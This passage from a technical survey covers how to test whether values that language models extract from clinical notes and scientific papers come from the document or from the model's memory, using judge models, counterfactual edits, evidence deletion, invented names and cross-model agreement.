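*ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this check that Apple uses when extracting facts from Wikipedia. One model extracts a fact, such as a person's date of birth. A second model, the "grounder", receives the fact and the text of the page and answers only "True" or "False". Software discards every fact marked "False".

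The grounder reduced hallucinated extractions by 35%, so about two-thirds still got through. The complete system raised the share of correct facts from 91% to 98.8%, but Khorshidi and colleagues credit that gain to a later step, which compares and ranks values from different extraction methods and sources. A hospital that extracts data from a single clinic note often has no second source to compare it with.

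The grounder's prompt has the model judge whether a fact "can be found from or grounded in the context". It includes no definition of "grounded" and no instruction to ignore what the model has learned elsewhere. That could matter a lot for Wikipedia, since most language models have learned from its pages.

### Splitting notes into single facts

Clinical sentences often contain several facts, which makes one verdict for the whole sentence hard to interpret. For example, "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan" contains two facts: there is fluid around the left lung, and there is more of it than before. *FACTEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) studied a method that first splits the text into individual facts.

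Four models split 2,168 notes from three hospital systems into facts. GPT-4o then judged whether each note supported the facts extracted from it and whether those facts together covered each sentence of the note. This produced 987,266 verdicts at about one cent each.

The judge had to reject a whole claim if any part of it was missing from the text. The sentence about the effusion therefore doesn't support "The CT scan shows that the pleural effusion is increased", because it doesn't mention the type of scan.

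Clinical experts checked 1,036 of the verdicts. GPT-4o accepted 96.1% of the claims the experts accepted, but rejected only 64.7% of the claims they rejected. These rates imply that the experts rejected about 310 claims and that GPT-4o accepted about 110 of them. Its overall accuracy was 86.7%, but a judge that accepted every claim would have scored about 70%.

The same model was too strict on MedNLI, an older test in which clinicians wrote statements about patients' medical histories, accepting only 76% of the statements it should have accepted. An error rate on one kind of text may therefore be a poor predictor of the error rate on another, so a team needs to test its judge on its own documents.

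Splitting text into facts also causes errors. For discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B only 0.60. When experts reviewed a sample of 20 lists of facts, they considered only one complete. Extraction avoids some of these errors because the fields of a record already separate the facts.

### How VeriFact compares with clinicians

The evidence for a claim may be spread over several notes. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks a summary of a hospital stay against the patient's whole record. It splits the summary into short claims and the notes into short statements, then finds up to 50 statements that seem relevant to each claim. Llama 3.1 70B uses these to label the claim "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

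In one example, a summary stated that doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The notes mentioned both, but gave a procedure as the reason for the tube. VeriFact labeled the claim "Not Supported", although a search for the key terms would have found them all.

To test the system, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. A majority vote settled most disagreements, and further review settled the rest. The table shows the results for summaries written by a language model.

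| Unit checked | VeriFact's best agreement with the final label | Agreement between clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

VeriFact and the clinicians scored almost the same on single claims. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact does better than the average clinician, but they compare its 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on single claims.

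Even that comparison favours VeriFact, because a majority vote contains fewer mistakes than one person's opinion and is therefore easier to match. If there were only two possible verdicts and clinicians made mistakes independently, 88.5% agreement between two clinicians would mean that each is right about 94% of the time. A fourth clinician would then match the majority of three about 93% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. For sentences, the same calculation gives about 90%, compared with 92.7% for VeriFact. VeriFact may be about as good as a clinician at this task, but the results don't establish that it is better.

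It did worse on summaries written by doctors, who had information that wasn't in the available notes. It often answered "Not Supported" when the clinicians had chosen "Not Addressed". Even with those two answers merged, it agreed with the clinicians only about 79% of the time. The distinction between the two answers is useful for extraction, since a contradicted value suggests that the model misread the document, while an unmentioned one suggests that the model supplied the value itself.

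### Finding the unsupported words

Some detectors mark the exact words that the source doesn't support, which helps when a field contains a long answer. If a model wrote "3.25 eV, measured in vacuum" for the running materials example, such a detector should mark only "measured in vacuum".

Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, trained a small model with 2 billion parameters to check whether a passage supports a value. They used examples from existing collections along with new ones. To create errors for the new examples, they had another model propose changing a few words in a correct answer. Software then applied the change, so they knew exactly where the error was.

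The detector's F1 score, which measures how well the characters it marked overlapped with the real errors, was 0.689 across all sources and 0.749 for answers based on computational linguistics papers. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.602 on those answers without special training. On computer code, the large general-purpose judges scored no more than 0.22, mainly because they marked correct new code as unsupported.

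The trained detector had an advantage because some of its training examples and many of the test errors came from the same process. Kovács and colleagues also required each inserted error to be detectable from the source text alone. The benchmark contains no clinical notes or materials papers, so anyone using the detector on them should first label a sample by hand.

### How a suspicion becomes a diagnosis

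A judge also has to check how certain the document's claims are. Doctors often write down illnesses they haven't confirmed, and AI note-writing tools may add possibilities that no doctor considered. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) calls this "diagnostic overcall" and tests whether other models pass it on.

The study used the records of 300 hospital admissions. For each test, a model rewrote a passage from a note without changing its meaning, then made a second version that mentioned an extra illness as a possibility. Other models summarised the patient's stay from each version, so any difference in how often the summaries included the illness came from the added mention.

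The main summarising model repeated the suspicion in 24.6% of cases when the added illness often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Rates across the six models tested ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. General scores for summary quality barely changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

The models almost always preserved the uncertainty. At most 0.6% of the summaries presented the illness as confirmed. The instructions may have helped, because they told the models to copy expressions such as "possible" and "cannot be excluded".

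Extraction can remove that uncertainty in one more step. Suppose a patient has swollen legs and no doctor has mentioned heart failure:

1. An AI tool writes "heart failure cannot be excluded" in a note.
2. A second model summarises the note and lists "possible heart failure".
3. An extraction system enters "heart failure" under "diagnosis", because the record has no place for "possible".

Liu and colleagues tested only the move from the first step to the second. The third step is a risk in any record that has no place to note certainty. A quotation check wouldn't catch it, because the words "heart failure" do appear in the summary.

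Such errors can affect treatment. A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged 14 of the added suspicions to be overcalls, meaning the patient's record did not support them. Seven of the 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

The judge in this study had to go by the words in the summary and not infer an illness from symptoms, risk factors, tests, treatment or a related diagnosis. The prompt listed several mistakes to avoid, such as counting swelling as a mention of heart failure or sepsis as a mention of septic shock. For any illness it reported, the judge had to copy an exact quotation that named it, and software checked the quotation.

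The clinician and the judge agreed in 22 of the 24 cases. The judge found all ten suspicions that the clinician thought had been passed on, and reported two more. This is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues didn't test the same judge without the special instructions, so we can't tell how much the instructions helped.

Another of their prompts, for checking single claims against a doctor's summary, treats certainty as part of the claim. If the doctor wrote "possible pneumonia" and the claim is "the patient has pneumonia", the judge must answer "contradicted". The judge must also ignore whether a claim is medically plausible. Both rules would suit most extraction systems.

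### When the judge has already learned the answer

Suppose a judge model receives the passage "Metformin 500 mg BID" and the claim "The man has type 2 diabetes". It has learned what metformin treats, so it may answer "supported". The model that extracted the diagnosis probably relied on the same knowledge, so the judge's approval adds little evidence. The main weakness of judge models is that they are most likely to miss a fact that the extracting model added to the passage when that fact is true and well known.

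The claims that GPT-4o wrongly accepted in the clinical notes may include errors of this kind, but some could be simple misreadings. A more direct test is to remove the source text. When Chundru and Biswas did this with their general classifier, its F1 for detecting hallucinations fell from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 on answers to factual questions.

The classifier could therefore judge those answers almost as well without any evidence. It may have remembered the facts or learned to recognise ChatGPT's invented answers. Either way, its high score doesn't show that it was comparing the answers with the source. Any team can run the same test on its judge by leaving the passage blank for a sample of claims. If the judge still labels them "supported", it isn't using the passage.

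The judges that Ding and colleagues tested had the definition of VeriGray's out-dependent class, sentences that need outside knowledge, in their prompt. They still found only a low share of these sentences and labelled most of the ones they missed as faithful.

When GPT-5 was given relevant web pages, its out-dependent labels were correct much more often, but it didn't find a larger share of the out-dependent sentences. The pages came from the collection that the human annotators saved while labelling the benchmark, so a real system would probably have less useful material.

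Ding and colleagues excluded the out-dependent sentences from the benchmark's main accuracy scores, so those scores don't reflect this weakness. GPT-5 scored 80.0% without the web pages and 81.4% with them. MiniCheck, a smaller model trained to check facts against documents, scored 61.8%.

When given web pages, GPT-5 labelled more than 60% of the sentences "explicitly supported", and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. An extraction system could automatically accept values with that label and send the rest to a reviewer, although its developers would need to measure the error rate again on their own documents.

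### Ways to keep outside knowledge out

The table lists five ways to reduce the problem, applied to the claim that the man who takes metformin has diabetes.

| Method | What changes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show only the span | The judge sees "Metformin 500 mg BID" but not the rest of the note. | Chung and colleagues got better agreement by showing more evidence, but didn't test for outside knowledge. |
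| Hide names | The passage becomes "DRUG-A 500 mg BID". | None from the studies of ODKE+, FactEHR, VeriFact, VeriGray or diagnostic overcall |
| Ask for the outside premise in words | The judge has to write "Doctors mostly prescribe metformin for type 2 diabetes." | None from those studies |
| Offer a "needs outside knowledge" answer | The judge doesn't have to choose between "supported" and "not supported". | Ding and colleagues found that models often failed to use it. |
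| Prohibit outside knowledge | The prompt forbids inferring a disease from its treatment. | Liu and colleagues found good agreement in 24 cases, but had no comparison without the rule. |

Showing the judge only the span removes other clues in the document but not what the judge has already learned. Leaving out the rest of the document can also hide the subject or a later correction. VeriFact agreed with the clinicians more often when Chung and colleagues increased the number of retrieved statements from 5 to 50. A sensible compromise is to show the span, any separate span that identifies the subject, and any passage that might contradict the value.

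Hiding names is worth testing properly because it removes the word that triggers the judge's knowledge. Software would replace "metformin" with "DRUG-A" in both the passage and the claim. The judge could still confirm that the man takes 500 mg of DRUG-A twice a day, but it would have much less reason to conclude that he has diabetes.

Running the judge with and without the names would give more information than either run alone. If it accepts a claim only with the names, the claim probably depends on outside knowledge about them. However, a dose or a measurement may still reveal a hidden name. The software also has to recognise synonyms. If it replaced "T2DM" but left "type 2 diabetes" unchanged, the judge might reject a correct value.

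Written premises are easier to review than a verdict alone. Software can compare the premise "Doctors mostly prescribe metformin for type 2 diabetes" with the inferences the project allows for the diagnosis field. But a judge may fail to detect its own use of outside knowledge and leave the premise out, so asking for premises works best when combined with hidden names or the blank-passage test.

### A worked judge prompt

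The following prompt combines several of these methods:

The checker decides whether the passage supports the claim and may use the meanings of ordinary words and standard abbreviations, convert units and do arithmetic. The checker must not fill a gap with any other knowledge, even if sure that the claim is true. The subject, property, number and unit, experimental condition, date, negation and degree of certainty must all match wherever the claim mentions them. The checker labels the claim **supported** if the passage alone establishes all of it, **contradicted** if the passage conflicts with it, **needs outside knowledge** if it follows only when a fact missing from the passage is added, and **not supported** if none of the other labels applies. The checker then copies the exact words in the passage that the claim depends on and states any outside fact it needs in a full sentence, writing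 "none" for either if there is nothing to record.

The passage is the running materials example: "TiO2 films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h were anatase, with a band gap of 3.25 eV, while films annealed at 800 °C were rutile." The table shows what the judge should output for three claims.

| | Stated value | Assisted inference | Imported fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | The films annealed at 450 °C had a band gap of 3.25 eV. | The films annealed at 800 °C had a tetragonal crystal structure. | Titanium dioxide melts at about 1,840 °C. |
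| **Answer** | Supported | Needs outside knowledge | Needs outside knowledge |
| **Words in the passage** | "TiO2 films annealed at 450 °C for 2 h were anatase, with a band gap of 3.25 eV" | "films annealed at 800 °C were rutile" | None |
| **Outside fact** | None | Rutile has a tetragonal crystal structure. | Titanium dioxide melts at about 1,840 °C. |

The assisted inference and the imported fact get the same answer but differ in the last two rows. The inference starts from words in the passage and needs a general rule. For the melting point, the outside fact repeats the claim, so the passage provides no support for it.

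Software can then search the document for the copied words and look up the outside fact in the project's list of permitted rules. If the list includes "Rutile has a tetragonal crystal structure", the record can store the crystal structure as inferred, with its premise and rule. The melting point has no premise in the document, so it shouldn't be stored as an extracted value.

The judge's answer also depends on how the claim is worded. Suppose the extraction model enters the handbook value of 3.0 eV as the band gap of the 800 °C films. If the claim is "The 800 °C films had a band gap of about 3.0 eV", the judge could combine "rutile" with the handbook figure and answer "needs outside knowledge". For a field that records measurements, the claim should be "The researchers measured a band gap of 3.0 eV in the 800 °C films", and the correct answer is then "not supported".

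## Testing whether a value came from the document or from memory

Suppose a paper reports a band gap of 3.0 eV for a rutile film, and a model enters 3.0 eV. The quotation is real and contains the value, and a judge model rates it as supporting the record. The model may still have taken the number from memory, because 3.0 eV is also the handbook figure for rutile. This record would be correct either way, but a model that relies on memory will get the next one wrong if that paper reports 3.1 eV.

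Changing the document can show where a correct value came from, which inspecting the record can't. A counterfactual edit deliberately changes a fact in the document to test whether the output changes too. A stated value or an assisted inference should change when the relevant fact does, while an imported fact should stay the same.

In the example clinical note, changing the creatinine from 1.4 to 1.1 mg/dL should change the creatinine field to 1.1 and raise the calculated eGFR from 57 to 76. In the example materials sentence, changing 3.25 eV to 3.31 eV should change the recorded band gap of the 450 °C films. If the record also gives 3.0 eV for the 800 °C films, that figure will probably stay the same, because it didn't come from the sentence.

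The table shows four tests based on this principle.

| Test | Control | Result that points to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Change a number or name in the document. | Run the unedited document again. | The output keeps the old value. |
| Remove the sentence that carries the fact. | Remove an unrelated sentence of similar length. | The output still contains the value. |
| Replace real names with invented ones. | Ask the model what it knows about the invented names. | The output contains facts about the real names. |
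| Give the model only the paper's title. | Use an invented title on the same subject. | The output matches the real paper but not the invented title's record. |

### Changing a number

A careful version of this test has five steps:

1. Choose fields that the model extracted correctly from the original document.
2. Ask the model for the same values without the document and save its answers.
3. Change each fact everywhere it occurs, including in tables and in any total that depends on it.
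4. Run the extraction again with the same prompt and settings.
5. Compare each output with the new value, the old value and the answer from step 2.

An experiment with drug doses shows why step 2 matters. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked models questions on six subjects and gave them documents with altered answers. For drug doses, they multiplied the correct figure by factors from 0.1 to 10. One document originally gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. Without the document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When the document was changed to say 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45, but when it was changed to 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20. Checking the answers only for the original value of 30 would have suggested that memory played no part.

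The olanzapine answers also show that an implausible edit can make a test misleading. Across the benchmark, models followed the document less often the further the document's value was from their own answer. A tenfold dose therefore tests whether a model rejects text that looks wrong, and the result may not apply to ordinary documents. In the example note, changing metformin from 500 mg to 850 mg is better than changing it to 5,000 mg.

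When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the model followed the document 61% of the time and kept its own answer 33% of the time. For Claude Opus, the figures were 31% and 59%. Wu and colleagues counted following the altered document as an error because their questions asked for the true answer, but in extraction it would be correct. These models date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 followed the document more often when the prompt forbade prior knowledge than when it invited the model to use its own judgement, so a team should run the test with the exact prompt it uses for extraction.

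Edits can also make a document contradict itself. If a note reads "creatinine 1.4, up from 1.2", changing only the 1.4 to 1.1 makes "up" false. *DeVisE* (2025) limits this risk by changing one item in a clinical note at a time, such as the patient's age or heart rate. It used a language model to find the vital signs for its 166,731 edited notes. People then checked the vital signs by hand and corrected errors in about 5% of them. At that rate, an unchecked test of 200 fields might contain ten broken edits, which could easily outnumber the memory errors.

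Some edits are useless because the right answer stays the same. Changing "rutile" to "anatase" can't test the inference that the films are tetragonal, since anatase is tetragonal too. Changing it to "brookite", another form of titanium dioxide, should change the answer to orthorhombic. But brookite normally turns into rutile when strongly heated, so the temperature in the sentence would have to change as well.

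### An example with 200 fields

Suppose a team edits 200 fields. The model returns the edited value in 180 cases, the original value in 12 and something else in 8. The memory rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

With only 12 cases, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which works well for small percentages, is:

> (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.06, n is 200 and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives (0.0696 ± 0.0343) ÷ 1.0192, or about 3.5% to 10.2%. This assumes the fields are independent. If the 200 fields came from 20 papers, one famous paper could account for several of the 12 cases, and the interval should be wider.

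Someone then has to read the 20 outputs that didn't follow the edit. Suppose that in 5 of the 12 cases, the editor had missed the old value in a figure caption. Those five tests are void, which leaves 7 cases of 195, or 3.6%, with an interval of about 1.7% to 7.2%. Suppose also that 4 of the 8 other outputs match what the model answered without the document, as with olanzapine. These probably came from memory too, which would raise the rate to 11 of 195, or 5.6%.

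The result applies only to fields for which the document gives a value. When the document gives none, the model has no stated value to use instead of its memory, so it may supply one from memory much more often.

### Removing the sentence

A direct test of whether a value came from the document is to delete the sentence that states it. The correct output is then an empty field or "not reported". For an assisted inference, the team deletes the premise. Without "Metformin 500 mg BID", nothing in the running note suggests diabetes, so a model that still enters it is probably relying on what is common in 62-year-old men.

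A model can also return the same value after its supporting sentence is deleted because the document stated the fact twice. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this test to models that check claims. Each model gave a verdict and cited the sentences that supported it. Software then deleted those sentences and asked the model again, for four rounds.

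| Share of GPT-4o-mini's original accuracy that remained | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact (research abstracts) | 37% | 1% |
| FEVER (Wikipedia articles) | 45% | 22% |

Deng and colleagues attribute the surviving verdicts to knowledge from training. That is plausible for FEVER, which includes claims about well-known subjects such as the band Queen. But on SciFact, almost no verdicts survived four rounds of deletion. If GPT-4o-mini had been answering from memory, deleting more sentences should have made little difference. Much of the 37% therefore probably came from evidence still in the abstract. Whoever runs such a test should check that the remaining text no longer supports a surviving value before attributing it to memory.

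A simpler test is to remove the whole document. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) did this with questions about Mexican regulations. Models answered 97% to 100% of them correctly with the evidence and 16% to 36% without it. Memory therefore can't explain most of the correct answers given with the evidence, although it could have supplied some of them.

### Replacing real names with invented ones

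Replacing one real name in the document with another can fail to reveal a value that came from memory. Suppose a document gives no melting point and the test changes "TiO2" to "ZnO". A model working from memory will replace titanium dioxide's melting point with zinc oxide's, about 1,975 °C, so its output will seem to follow the document. Using an invented material name avoids this problem because the model has no melting point to remember for it.

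*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, with twelve questions for each, and ten fictitious versions of every text with new names, dates and numbers. Written rules kept the new details consistent. If a text mentioned fourteen casualties, for example, the injured and the dead still had to add up to the total. Events also had to stay in order and numbers within plausible ranges. Annotators spent about 200 hours on the work and had to correct almost half of the questions and answers that an AI system had drafted.

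All nine models were less accurate on the fictitious versions. On questions whose answers the text gave outright, which are the closest to extraction, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 9.3 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for six models. On questions that required reasoning, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and all nine drops were significant.

The models' mistakes suggest that they had not been reciting remembered answers. When a model got a fictitious question wrong, it rarely gave the answer from the real article. It did so in at most 1.0% of wrong answers to the simple questions and in 1.0% to 3.2% of those to the reasoning questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that was six or seven of 325 wrong reasoning answers. Familiar names seem to help models read a text correctly without supplying the answer. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how often models answer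 from memory. To estimate that, a team has to count how often the real article's facts appear in the output, though this count misses cases in which the model remembers the real fact incorrectly.

Accuracy was lowest when about half the names and numbers had been replaced with fictitious ones, and it partly recovered when all of them had been. Tighidet and colleagues suggest this is because a mixed text pairs familiar names with unfamiliar claims.

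They also asked questions that the texts couldn't answer, like the question about penicillin allergy in the running note. Some models declined to answer slightly more often when the names were fictitious and others less often, so the results don't show whether familiar names make models more likely to fill in missing fields.

Replacing real names with invented ones works better for testing stated values than for testing inferences that rely on domain knowledge. If an invented mineral name replaces "rutile", nobody can infer the crystal structure from the name, so the correct output is an empty field.

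The invented names also need checking, because a model may treat them as real. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues asked 57 models how much they knew about 200 bacteria that don't exist. The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of their answers, and the worst did so in about 65%. Some names combined a real genus with an invented species, as in *Escherichia phantasmus*. Such names are unsuitable for a memory test because the model can draw on what it knows about the genus.

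### Asking for the record with only the title

In this test, the model receives a paper's title and an empty record to fill in, and it may answer "unknown". If a value matches the paper, the model could have filled in that field without reading the paper, but this doesn't prove that it did so during the real extraction.

A model's value may also match the paper's because of general knowledge. Given only the title "Optical properties of rutile TiO2 films", a model might enter a band gap of 3.0 eV without having seen the paper. If it also enters 3.0 eV for an invented title about rutile, the value more likely came from the standard handbook figure than from memory of the paper.

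*Priced Guidance* (2026) uses titles to find papers that models can describe from memory. Claude Opus 5 described the problem, method and findings of 849 papers from their titles alone, and a judge model scored each description from 0 to 100. Recall was high for papers dated up to November 2025 and dropped sharply for later ones. The main study excluded any paper on which one of its models scored 80 or more.

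A model can know what a paper is about without knowing its numbers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported that it recalled 14 of 180 papers. The researchers also asked it for each paper's main effect size, a standardised measure of how large a result is. None of the recalled figures came within 0.20 of the published one. A title-only test should therefore cover the same fields as the real extraction, because a good summary or a claim to recognise the paper is weak evidence that the model remembers their values.

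Another test compares a model's accuracy on papers published before and after its training. *MeXtract* (2025) found no sign that exposure to older papers had helped Qwen2.5 3B, which scored about 58% for every publication year from 2023 to 2025. The model could still have remembered a few fields without noticeably changing the average, and papers from different years may not be equally difficult.

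Clinical notes have no titles, and most have never been public. The closest equivalent to testing with a paper's title alone is to give the model only the opening of the note, such as "62-year-old man, seen for follow-up", and an empty record to fill in. Any diagnosis it enters is a guess based on what such patients usually have.

### Following an absurd document

A model that passes these tests will also follow a document that makes no sense. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about whether a treatment worked better than an alternative, and reports of the relevant clinical trials. They replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball or SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

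The nine models mostly reached the same conclusions after the real treatment was replaced. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, the replacement raised the average share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. One model flagged a paper that listed cocaine as part of an HIV treatment, but such objections were rare when the models had the trial reports. Another model interpreted "SIM card" as possibly meaning a flat, absorbable material.

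An extraction model should copy the treatment as the document states it, even when it is wrong, just as it should copy a mistyped creatinine value from a note. A model that corrected the treatment without flagging the change might also "correct" a surprising result that was true.

A record that matches its document can still mislead people who use it without the document. A doctor who searches a database for treatments sees a drug and an outcome, but not that the paper was fraudulent or that a conversion error had changed the drug's name. A system therefore also needs a way to flag documents that seem wrong.

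The study is also weaker evidence about memory than it may seem, because a model that accepts a toaster as a treatment might still reject a modest change to a well-known dose. No model has learned the results of a trial of bowling balls, so no remembered answer competed with the text. With olanzapine, GPT-4o had a specific dose in memory and often preferred it. The replaced treatment also appeared throughout the trial reports, which may be harder to ignore than one altered number. In a small case study, Mo and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of "toaster" came to resemble that of a medical treatment after about six mentions.

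### The model's own account and its confidence

Asking the model where each value came from would take much less work. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four open models answer that question. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every word, which affect what it writes later. The researchers had each model answer a simple factual question with a document present, altered the stored results, and then asked the model whether its answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge.

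Removing or replacing the stored results for the document never changed the reply. The researchers also copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run with the same wording but a different document, and the reply changed every time. The reply therefore depends on information stored when the model produced the answer, not on rereading the document.

That is more encouraging than if the model had made up an explanation afterwards. But the traces may show only that a relevant document was present. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France, the model reports the document as its source, even though it would have answered "Paris" without it. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model's first report was the expected one, so their results can't show how often such reports are right, and they don't claim the reports are reliable.

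The "stated" or "inferred" status in an extraction record is a report of the same kind. A different model that reviews the record later doesn't even have the original traces. Counterfactual edits can test the status. If the model labels a value "stated" but still gives the same value after its source sentence is changed, the label is wrong.

A model's confidence, measured as the probability it gives to its answer, doesn't show whether the answer came from the document or from memory either. In the study of absurd treatments, adding the trial reports concentrated the probability on one answer whether the treatment was real or absurd. A model can be just as confident about a lattice constant it has memorised.

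The model's confidence when it answers without the document is more useful. In ClashEval, models were less likely to follow a document if they had given their own answer a high probability beforehand. For each 10-percentage-point increase in that probability, the tendency to follow the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. A team with a limited budget could therefore start by editing the fields that the model answers most confidently without the document.

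### Agreement between runs and models

Many teams run an extraction several times, or with several models, and trust the values that agree. Repeating an extraction can expose values that change between runs, but not those that are wrong every time. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) ran seven models five times each on 18 papers about how calcium binds to a heart protein. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in only some, and 4.4% were wrong in all five.

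Comparing different models revealed mistakes in the human reference data, including a wrong conversion factor. These were easy to spot because almost every model's output differed from the reference. The reference data came from a 2006 review that may have been in the models' training data. The values that corrected the review's mistakes weren't recalled from it, but when a model's value matches the review, we can't tell whether the model extracted it from the paper or recalled it.

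Agreement is weak evidence when models have learned the same facts from similar training text. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

> shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, this rises to 3.25%. In the worst case that Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

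In tests that read the models' internal activity, choosing models from different developers lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the rate rose slightly. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more similar. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that a model's agreement with itself on hard science and mathematics questions was only a weak sign that it was right, and was least useful for the most consistent model.

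Models can make the same error for reasons other than shared memory. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) compared four systems that looked for loan conditions in company filings. When all four reported that a filing had none, they were wrong in about 5% of cases. In the 16 shared misses found in a sample, the systems hadn't simply overlooked a clause in the text they received. Four models that read the same badly converted PDF could likewise agree that a value is missing when it isn't.

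Disagreement between models can also be misleading. In *From API to Action*, four models extracted details of brain-stimulation trials and gave identical descriptions of the stimulated area only 48.6% of the time. The paper attributes these mismatches mainly to differences in wording, and it recommends human review chiefly for the rare errors that all the models share.

Counterfactual edits to the document can make agreement between models more informative. If two models give the same dose and both change it when the document changes, they are using the document, but if both keep the old dose, they probably both memorized it in training.

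### Training on scientific text

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared models further trained on scientific papers with the general-purpose models they came from. The models had to write a paragraph about a scientific concept and then give references, without any source document.

On average, the scientific models made fewer claims that the checking software could verify and gave fewer valid references than their base models. The citation score of the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 fell from 0.300 to 0.177 after scientific training. The scientific models also gave their own text lower probabilities but used more confident wording. Results for factual claims varied between model pairs, and OpenScholar, which can look up papers, did better than its base model on one measure. The software's verdicts matched those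 of experts only modestly, so small differences mean little.

So training on scientific text can increase hallucination when a model writes from memory. The study doesn't show whether it has the same effect in extraction, where the model has a document to follow.

Deleting the evidence comes closer to testing whether a model's answer came from the document. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on claims that always came with evidence. Before this training, the model kept 52% of its accuracy on SciFact after software deleted the sentences the model had cited. Afterwards it kept 90%, probably in part because none of its training examples had "no verdict" as the right response. When the training also included examples without the evidence, the model kept 8%. A team that trains its own extraction model should therefore include documents that lack some of the values, with empty fields as the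 correct answers.

Training rewards also matter. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares two models that answer medical questions using retrieved evidence. When irrelevant text replaced the evidence, the model trained only to get the right answer lost 5 percentage points of accuracy, while the model also rewarded for using the evidence faithfully lost 17, which suggests that it relied on the evidence much more.

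*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a more drastic approach, hiding the names of people, places and other things throughout training. The models' accuracy on factual questions asked without a document fell to 2.9%, and they relied more on the text they were given. But if training also hid the names of drugs and minerals, a model might never learn that metformin treats diabetes or that rutile is tetragonal, and then it couldn't make the inferences that a project's designers want to allow.

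## Handling values that are true but not in the document

A model that fills in a remembered fact, such as the melting point of titanium dioxide, is often right. A support check or a counterfactual edit can show that the value didn't come from the document. Deleting every such value would remove useful inferences, but keeping them all would mix general knowledge with reported data.

### A decision procedure

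There are four possible outcomes for a value that fails a support check. The system can reject it, store it as an assisted inference with its premise, put it in a separate column with an outside source, or send it to an expert. Five steps, taken in order, settle most cases:

1. Search the rest of the document. If another passage states the value, correct the span and keep the value as stated.
2. See whether the document gives a different value for the same field. If it does, record the document's value, and involve an expert only if there is a specific reason to doubt it.
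3. Decide whether the value depends on this particular patient, sample or experiment. If it doesn't, look it up in a named source and put it in a separate column, or reject it if nobody needs it.
4. Check whether the field accepts inferred values. If it doesn't, reject the value.
5. Look for a premise in the document and an approved rule. If they give one answer, store the value as an assisted inference. If there is a premise but no rule, or the rule gives several answers, send the value to an expert. If there is no premise, reject it.

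The table applies these steps to five cases.

| Value from the model | What the document gives | Deciding step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug class: biguanide | "Metformin 500 mg BID" | 5 | Assisted inference, with "Metformin" as the premise |
| Respiratory rate: 18 breaths per minute | No respiratory rate | 4 | Reject |
| Melting point of TiO2: 1,840 °C | No melting point | 3 | Separate column, with a handbook as the source |
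| Measured yield strength: 409 MPa | Two contributions to the strength, 165 and 244.3 MPa | 4 | Reject |
| DNA sequence of a primer: AGAGTTTGATCCTGGCTCAG | Only the primer's name, 27F | 5 | Expert |

The first step matters because many values that seem unsupported have support elsewhere. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) describes a system that extracts relationships from two companies' annual reports. Text matching alone suggested that the model had hallucinated the subjects of 65.2% of the relationships. The figure fell to 1.6% after a judge model allowed for different ways of referring to the same thing.

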